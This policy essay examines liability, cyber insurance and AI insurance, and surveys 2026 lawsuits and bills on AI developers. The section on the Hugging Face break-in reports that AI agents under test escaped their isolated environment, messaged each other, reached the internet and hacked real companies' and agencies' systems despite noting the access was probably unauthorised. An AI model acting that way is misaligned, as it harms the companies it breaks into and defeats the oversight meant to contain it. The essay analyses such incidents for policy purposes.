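Liability mainly gives a company a reason to prevent breaches, but its developers must also know how. The password studies suggest that both weak motives and missing knowledge lead to insecure code. Some freelancers could have added security in a few hours but waited to be asked, and one used Base64 despite knowing it was the wrong method. Others tried to protect the passwords but failed because they misunderstood the task.

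Liability may still be needed even though simply asking for security had a large effect. In the freelancer study, the client decided whether to ask, and a client that expected to pay for a breach would have more reason to ask and to hire someone who could check the work. Without such a check, the company is like a used-car buyer who can't judge the quality of what they are buying. The researchers deliberately accepted anything that looked hashed, as a client without expertise might, and several freelancers passed with Base64.

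Better tools can make up for some missing knowledge. Half of the students in the earlier password studies used a programming framework with secure password storage built in. Of those who used it to store passwords securely, all but one scored 6 out of 7, while secure solutions written without it scored from 2 to 6. A liable company could require such tools. If the law listed specific flaws to avoid, as James Dempsey proposed, the company could start with tools that prevent those flaws.

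Since the freelancer study, AI coding tools may have made ignorance less of an obstacle to secure coding, because a programmer can now ask an AI model how to store passwords. But Rass and colleagues warn that such tools could also produce more insecure code, and a programmer who never thinks about security may not ask for secure code or check the result.

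## What cyber insurance did to the incentive

Volunteers in the laboratory paid for the accidents they were liable for, but a company can pay an insurer to take on the loss. Cyber insurance covers costs such as investigators, lawyers and settlements, so a law that increases liability may affect many companies mainly by raising their premiums. Whether they take more care depends on how the insurer sets the premium and what it requires of them.

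### Premiums that follow risk

In the worked example, a company could spend $5 million a year on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $300 million breach from 10% to 4%. Suppose the company is strictly liable for the full $300 million and insures all of it. Ignoring overheads, an insurer that could see the company's precautions would charge $30 million a year without this precaution and $12 million with it. The company would save $18 million a year in premiums, the same amount by which the precaution would reduce its expected losses if it had no insurance.

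An insurer that could not see whether a company had taken the precaution would have to charge the same premium either way. Companies would gain nothing by taking it, so they would skip it, a problem known as moral hazard, and the premium would settle at $30 million.

Insurers can limit it by leaving part of the loss with the customer. The table shows how much the company would save by taking the precaution under different policies.

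| Insurance | Yearly saving from the precaution | Buys it for $5m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18m | Yes |
| Full cover, premium follows risk | $18m | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | No |
| Flat premium, company pays the first $50m | $3m | No |
| Flat premium, insurer pays only the first $100m | $12m | Yes |

The last row matters for large losses because a company that has used up its cover, as Progress nearly has for MOVEit, pays any further costs itself, however its insurer set the premium. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks the precaution, which may encourage companies to take it even if the insurer cannot calculate the right discount.

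### From breach notices to ransomware

The first cyber insurance policies, sold in the late 1990s, had narrow cover and low limits, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. California's breach notification law, passed in 2002, gave companies a reason to buy more cover because it led to more lawsuits. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how companies turned to insurers to pay for lawyers and settlements.

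Ordinary business policies did not mention hacking, so insurers paid for losses they had never priced, a problem they called "silent cyber". They responded by excluding those losses and selling separate cyber policies.

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped insurance would improve computer security the way fire insurance encourages people to install sprinklers. Insurers would learn from past claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for them. They could also revise their requirements at each annual renewal, while a regulator might take years to change a rule.

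The cyber insurance market grew and made money. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims in 2017. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced large attacks well, because NotPetya alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses that year. But some of those losses fell on other kinds of insurance. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies.

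Ransomware then surprised insurers. Claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto less secure systems at home, and notes that the share of premiums paid out in claims later returned to its earlier level. But the pandemic cannot explain the 2019 losses, and an insurer that recovers by raising everyone's premiums gives no customer a reason to be careful.

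### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on liability

Insurance law specialist Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff argue that insurers failed to do what officials had hoped in 2012. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to fail in the same way with AI.

Insurers began with poor data. The law made companies report stolen personal data but not most other attacks, and companies that feared lawsuits or bad publicity kept quiet. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims did not predict new ones well. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often cannot learn from their own claims. The lawyers they provide after a breach sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use the record in court.

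Insurers also relied on questionnaires instead of inspections. A company might truthfully answer that it used *multi-factor authentication*, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection would need technical experts and access to the company's systems, and customers could avoid it by choosing a less demanding insurer. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry. A careful retailer and a careless one of the same size would pay about the same, as in the flat-premium rows of the table.

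*AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a post on the Shostack + Friends security blog, is similarly sceptical. It says that insurers generally have little idea what leads to serious losses.

One attack can also hit many of an insurer's customers at once. An insurer can spread its fire risk across different towns, but companies everywhere use Windows and the same few cloud providers. Cyber insurers have therefore limited how much cover they sell and excluded some of the worst events, such as attacks by foreign governments.

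Schwarcz and Wolff expect all of this to be harder with AI. A victim may never find out that an attacker used an AI model to write the malicious code, and there is little agreement on which safeguards make a model safe. Thousands of businesses also depend on a handful of models. If AI developers became liable for more harm, insurers would probably base their premiums on company size and help them avoid losing lawsuits, without making their models much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules set in advance are likely to change developers' behaviour significantly. They would start with mandatory AI incident reports, audits and tests.

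They concede that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers. A regulator can at least compel companies to report incidents, but it would still have to work out which safeguards to require. Their argument also applies best to companies that insure most of what they might owe. If a developer's possible losses are far larger than its cover, a badly priced policy weakens its incentive to invest in safety less.

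### What insurers did require

Trout (2026) replies directly in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, arguing that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and have agreed on some precautions to demand, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for signs of intrusion. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, says insurers' worries about cyberattacks helped make multi-factor authentication standard.

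Such conditions probably matter more than discounts. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the most a policy will pay, so $10 million of cover would cost $5,000 to $50,000 a year. Even a 20% discount would save at most $10,000, which would not pay for much security work. Without cover, the company could lose a contract with a customer that requires it.

Schwarcz and Wolff know that insurers require these controls but doubt that insurers can check whether companies set them up properly. Multi-factor authentication might also have spread without insurers, as attacks grew and the tools became easier to use. Wolff was somewhat more positive about cyber insurance by May 2026, writing in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* that more data had helped insurers give better advice on protecting systems and that regulation had also become more active.

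Trout also thinks that crude pricing has some value. If a premium rises with the scale of a risky activity, a company has a reason to do less of it, even if the insurer cannot judge how carefully the company does it. The effect depends on what the insurer measures. If a company deleted half its customer records, a breach would do less harm, but a premium based on revenue would stay the same.

### Whether insured companies take more care

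Little direct evidence shows whether cyber insurance makes companies more secure, and simply comparing insured companies with uninsured ones would be misleading. Insured companies might look safer because insurers had turned away the careless ones, or less safe because companies that expect attacks buy more insurance or because ransomware gangs prefer victims whose insurers can pay. A better study would compare companies whose insurers began to require the same precaution at different times.

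Other kinds of insurance provide better evidence. In a 2011 study that Trout cites, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White examined underground fuel tanks. One state stopped using a public fund to pay for leaks and left tank owners to buy private insurance, with premiums that depended on risk. Leaks fell by more than 20%. The study supports pricing by risk, but it compares private insurance with a public fund, so it does not show that insured owners take more care than uninsured ones.

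Trout also cites research on drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became a further 30% safer. But one study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful, and another found that liability insurance for pollution worsened companies' environmental performance. Trout concludes that few studies are powerful enough to show how much insurance itself reduces losses.

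### When insurers reduce harm

Cristian Trout argues that whether insurance reduces harm depends first on how well companies would behave without it. If they already take the right amount of care, insurance can only weaken their incentive to do so. If they neglect a risk, an insurer with its own money at stake may push them to do better. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but AIUC did not fund the research.

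Trout expects insurers to put the most effort into prevention when they specialise in one industry and cover a few large customers against rare but very expensive accidents. *Mutuals*, insurers owned by their customers, have the best record, and they benefit directly when losses fall. Competition can weaken prevention because, once an insurer has made a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price. Cyber insurance has mostly lacked these advantages, which may explain why Trout reads its history differently from Schwarcz and Wolff but agrees with them on many of its faults.

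Trout also favours clear and strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to prevent accidents. It also has little reason to fund research that would raise the standard of reasonable care, since its customers would then have to meet the higher standard. Strict liability removes much of the incentive to act this way, although Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it could make insuring against injury much more expensive.

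Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. In the 1950s, insurers would not cover US nuclear plants, and electricity companies would not build them without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, settled who was liable, and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a joint company, now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can charge more after a bad inspection.

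A 1981 study used nuclear insurance premiums to estimate how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. The result was about once in 400 years of operation per reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review found that the insurers' figure fitted the accident record better. Insurers tend to charge extra when they are uncertain, so they may have expected damage less often than their premiums implied. Accurate pricing is also only indirect evidence that insurers made plants safer, because a federal regulator was inspecting the same plants.

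Frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, meets some of Trout's conditions. Only a few companies develop it, and each has reasons to neglect safety. They are racing for customers, their rivals benefit from their safety research, and one company's disaster could damage them all. But the technology changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and insurers do not want to cover catastrophes. Trout therefore doubts that insurance will make developers much safer unless the government steps in.

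Trout proposes requiring the leading developers to insure against a short list of catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. They could not use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Insurers probably wouldn't provide much more than $500 million on their own, so the developers would have to form a mutual, or the government could force insurers into a joint company like the one for nuclear power. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit even for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year.

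CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may run the same AI model. Trout's plan partly avoids this problem by insuring the developer rather than every business that uses its model. To succeed, it would still need competitors who are willing to inspect one another strictly, or insurers who learn to assess models that even the developers do not fully understand.

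### AI cover in 2026

Many existing policies cover AI losses because they don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the silent cyber problem. In both cases, insurers worry about paying for risks they have not priced.

The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. The other two each exclude a narrower set of harms (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

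On 23 April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to CSIS. More than 60 insurers have filed such requests this year. The insurer W.R. Berkley's exclusion is especially broad. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a claimant said AI was involved.

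Approval only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG sought permission to use exclusions but said it had no current plans to do so. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Some British insurers are instead adding wording that explicitly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

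Counting exclusions can overstate how much cover has disappeared, because each kind of policy is meant to cover only some risks. CSIS reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance, in which about 80% of the combinations are excluded. If exactly one kind of policy covered each risk, 88% of the combinations would be excluded, yet every risk would be covered. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a mixture of explicit cover, silent cover and exclusions.

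Claims were also very limited as of October, according to John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, who warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS reports that the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect a dedicated market to develop, as it did for cyber risk.

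That market has started small. Munich Re pays customers if an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for errors such as false answers, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet its safety standard for AI agents and have outsiders test the agents every three months. That is close to what officials in 2012 hoped cyber insurance would do, but the policies are too new to show whether the tests prevent losses. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, compares the idea to early fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings.

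### Developers that cannot insure

The largest AI developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks in October 2025, according to a newspaper report that CSIS cites. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and the company is reportedly paying at least part of it from its own funds.

A lack of insurance removes the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. A developer with $300 million of cover that lost a $1.5 billion case would pay at least $1.2 billion itself, so it would have a strong reason to prevent the loss even if its premium did not depend on its safety. This assumes that its managers take rare disasters seriously, which Trout doubts, and that the developer can pay. In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a $20 billion judgment but that several AI start-ups could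 not, which would make them judgment-proof for such a loss.

A large developer can set money aside in a captive insurer, as Google, Meta and Microsoft have done for some other risks. This may help it pay claims, but no independent insurer checks its safety. A small developer may lose business, because many companies will not buy from an uninsured supplier. Riedenstein expects this pressure to encourage clearer safety standards. The pressure could also drive out small developers that are careful but cannot prove it to an insurer, much as asset requirements do in Shavell's model.

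OpenAI's standard business terms generally limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, although the company offers separate protection against intellectual property claims. A deployer whose own insurance excludes AI would therefore have to bear most of a large loss itself. This risk gives it a reason to choose a safe model, but it has only a few developers to choose from and little power to negotiate.

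Victims may still go unpaid if neither company has enough money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, argues that insurance can help compensate victims but probably won't work without liability, because a company has little reason to insure against harm it doesn't have to pay for.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a government scheme for losses too large for private insurers, but wait for better data before starting it. Fathom, which funded the CSIS paper, promotes independent checks on AI systems, which CSIS also recommends. A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, sketched how such a scheme might work. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, a fund paid for by the industry would cover losses into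 the low tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. If the government charged nothing for its share, developers would have less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

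## AI developers: break-ins by AI agents, lawsuits and bills

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, so a claimant would not need to find an anonymous criminal or trace a chain of contracts, unlike in the MOVEit case. If the law makes it hard to recover losses even here, recovering them will probably be harder in most other cases involving AI agents.

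### The Hugging Face break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well AI agents running on several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, and they had fewer safeguards than the models OpenAI sells. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck left the test environment and searched for answers on other companies' systems. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

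The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. By 28 July OpenAI had found four more services that its agents had breached, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

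Anthropic and Meta each later disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. In September the news site Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the SEC and tried to hack an Education Department website.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, both of which the tests were meant to prevent. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen.

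### Who has paid

Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in and secure its systems. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power, but did not sue. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). No payment seems to have been announced since. The computing power would have helped Hugging Face's users build defences against cyberattacks, so it would not have been compensation in the ordinary sense.

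In Shavell's model, a company faces no liability if nobody sues it. Hugging Face may have decided that good relations with a leading AI developer were worth more than the damages it could win.

The break-in still had consequences for OpenAI, which stopped using the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its security. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and Fortune expected its handling of the break-in to affect the share price. If investors valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, a 0.1% fall would cost its shareholders $1 billion, ten times what Delangue asked for. Reputation could therefore be a stronger incentive than liability, at least when the public learns about the incident.

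### What a victim could claim

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets the victim of a break-in sue for its financial losses, including the cost of an investigation, if they reach $5,000 within a year. But the access must have been intentional, and OpenAI's staff had told the agents to attack practice targets. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, but it is far from clear that a court would treat that as OpenAI's intention. The Act also excludes claims over the negligent design of software.

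California has a similar law against knowingly accessing a computer without permission. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI under this law in a California court on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The warning in late May supports this claim, but they could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing that the agents would break into another company. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

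LASST does not own the computers the agents entered, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. The law does not provide damages, so Hugging Face would get nothing if LASST won.

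LASST instead wants a court order that would push OpenAI to change how it develops models. Such an order could affect safety more directly than damages would, but that depends heavily on its wording. Part of the requested order would bar OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access, which might not cover another break-in that nobody at the company expected. LASST has also asked for a broader ban on unfair business practices.

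OpenAI cannot defend itself in California by arguing that the agents acted on their own, because a state law, AB 316, has ruled out that defence since January 2026. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the victim was partly to blame. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, so a court might divide the loss between the two companies.

Negligence is probably a better basis for a claim by Hugging Face, which would not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended or knew about the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI saw models escaping the test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue. Under the Hand formula, a court would compare the cost of pausing the tests with the expected harm a pause would have prevented. The warning made a break-in more foreseeable,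 and OpenAI later accepted delays long enough to fix the problem. But much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and investigators' fees, so the company might have to overcome the economic loss rule.

Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold its developers strictly liable under current law. Without strict liability, claimants would have to prove carelessness in an industry that has few settled safety practices. Anat Lior, another law professor, thinks claimants could sometimes prove it without examining the model. For example, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong with the car.

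Claimants against OpenAI also have unusually good evidence because the company published a technical report on the break-in. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Schwarcz and Wolff described the same problem in cyber insurance, where lawyers avoided recording which safeguards a breached company had in place.

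Responsibility will be harder to assign when a customer is running the agent. In an Australian case described by Axios, a man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and asked his agent to get him one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person off the list. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the man might all share the blame, but hardly anyone would sue over a fitness class. If agents cause many small losses like this, developers will pay for few of them.

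### Lawsuits over harm to users

Many lawsuits against AI developers concern what chatbots told their users. Axios counted a dozen against OpenAI, including some that claim ChatGPT contributed to deaths and mental distress. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

Two legal groups filed seven more cases in California that November, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In one, Cedric Lacey is suing over the death of his son Amaurie. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two groups, lists claims for negligence and strict product liability. If a court finds that ChatGPT is a defectively designed product, Lacey may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. These cases also avoid the economic loss rule and most doubts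 about standing, because the claimants allege death or serious injury.

Several of the suits accuse OpenAI of neglecting a specific precaution. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week because of competition from other developers. If true, this resembles the race to release early that Anderson described in 2001. No court has yet tested the allegation, and Lines would also have to show that more testing would have prevented his injuries.

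In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI over a user who had stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reported her allegation that the company called her warning about him "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Doe is an outsider, like the people whose data leaked through MOVEit, so OpenAI may argue that it owed her no duty of care. The warning strengthens her case because suspending his account would have taken little effort.

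States can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September the state's attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than damages in any single case.

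The best-known settlement involves Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue and treated the app as a product for claims about its design, rather than about the ideas its chatbots expressed. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Such a settlement may deter the company that pays it, but it gives other developers little idea of what similar harm would cost them.

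AI developers can also win in court. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received a false statement from ChatGPT that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and Walters had not shown that it was negligent. Under a fault standard, a plaintiff must show that the developer was at fault as well as that its model made a harmful mistake.

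### What the bills in Congress would change

None of the federal bills on AI liability had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue. It would classify AI systems as products, as Senator Josh Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as possible claimants. It does not list companies, so Hugging Face might have to rely on an attorney general to bring a case. The bill might apply to a model that was never released, because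 it defines developers to include companies that build systems for their own use.

The bill would make a developer liable for harm caused by its failure to exercise reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that claimants could also sue over a failure to warn, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect that existed when the system was deployed. The bill would not impose general strict liability.

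The AI LEAD Act would also override contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm caused by AI. Suppose a deployer pays OpenAI $2 million a year and loses $50 million because of a defect in the model. OpenAI's standard terms would generally limit the deployer's claim to $2 million. Under the bill, a court could refuse to enforce that limit, although the deployer might have to sue under another law because it is a company. Arbitration clauses might also be unenforceable, since the bill covers terms that restrict where or how someone can bring a claim.

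Under the bill, a deployer would normally drop out of a case if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the deployer had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. In data breach cases, by contrast, claimants often sue the breached company and not the developer. If the AI developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay instead. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem for victims and give deployers a reason to avoid developers that could not pay. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, which might compensate more people but could not make developers' past decisions safer.

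Two proposals from autumn 2026 focus on agents. Representative Lori Trahan published one of them, the CLAIM Act, as a draft on 7 October. It would help third parties bring claims against AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The economic case for liability is strong because a third party like Hugging Face has no contract with the developer and no chance to choose a safer model.

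A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described it as upcoming on the same day. According to Roll Call, Hawley's support for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Criminal penalties could deter managers even at a company too poor to pay damages. Their effect would depend on whether prosecutors had to prove that someone intended the hacking or only that the company was careless.

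Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their AI system to serve a client. If an AI system missed a tumour on a scan, for example, the patient could sue the doctor but perhaps not the developer. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works and its known limitations, and keep that information up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

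This makes sense if doctors can catch such mistakes more cheaply than developers can prevent them. The disclosures would help doctors decide when to trust the model. But a developer could keep its protection by publishing a known weakness instead of fixing it, even if a fix would be cheap.

| Proposal | Main change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Federal right to sue AI developers; limits on contract waivers | Introduced September 2025 |
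| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Reported as introduced, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft, October 2026 |
| RISE Act | Protection from lawsuits when professionals use AI | Introduced June 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Audits, incident reports and civil penalties | Draft, June 2026 |
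| GUARD Act | Criminal penalties for some chatbot harms to children | Passed committee, April 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty to be able to shut a model down | Introduced July 2026 |

The last four proposals in the table differ in how much they rely on lawsuits. The Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Great American AI Act would rely more on regulators. It would require large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, as Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The bill would override state laws on developing AI models but keep ordinary negligence claims, according to Hujber, writing for the research group SSTI.

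The GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or encourage them to harm themselves. Senator Josh Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously. Nextgov/FCW reported in *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure. A kill switch limits the damage only if someone notices the problem, and OpenAI's agents first entered Hugging Face's systems more than a week before an alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.

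Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Starting in January, they plan to pursue independent testing of advanced AI, stronger consumer protections and possibly clearer rules on when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. They had not settled on a specific bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any that pass, so a liability law would need Republican support.

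### California chose reporting over liability

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general, but not victims, could have sued under it. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it applied only to the largest models.

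A year later Newsom signed SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million in computing power. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no general duty to take reasonable care, so a developer can comply by following its own published plan.

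SB 53 does not stop people from suing under other laws, but it gives them limited help. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so a victim may never see them. Breach notification laws exposed companies to more lawsuits by requiring them to tell the people affected, whereas reports under SB 53 go mainly to officials. The law's definition of a serious incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify.

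New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would instead have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, but it did not pass that year.

Governor Newsom signed two California bills in 2026 that set up independent checks on AI, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Under SB 813, a state agency will choose organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The deadlines for these steps are January 2028 and January 2029. Neither law includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

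### The EU's withdrawn directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had failed to meet a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the failure caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

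The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The revised Product Liability Directive partly overlaps with the proposal, but only individuals can claim under the directive. The proposal would also have helped companies pursue negligence claims under national law, including some claims for purely financial losses.

The Hugging Face break-in revived the issue. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their agents, but the EU's AI rules may not cover the research model OpenAI blamed, according to Constantin's report on the warning signs. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability in the European Parliament, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Socialists wanted to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak,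 a Green member, called for a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI, which could include models that a company never releases.

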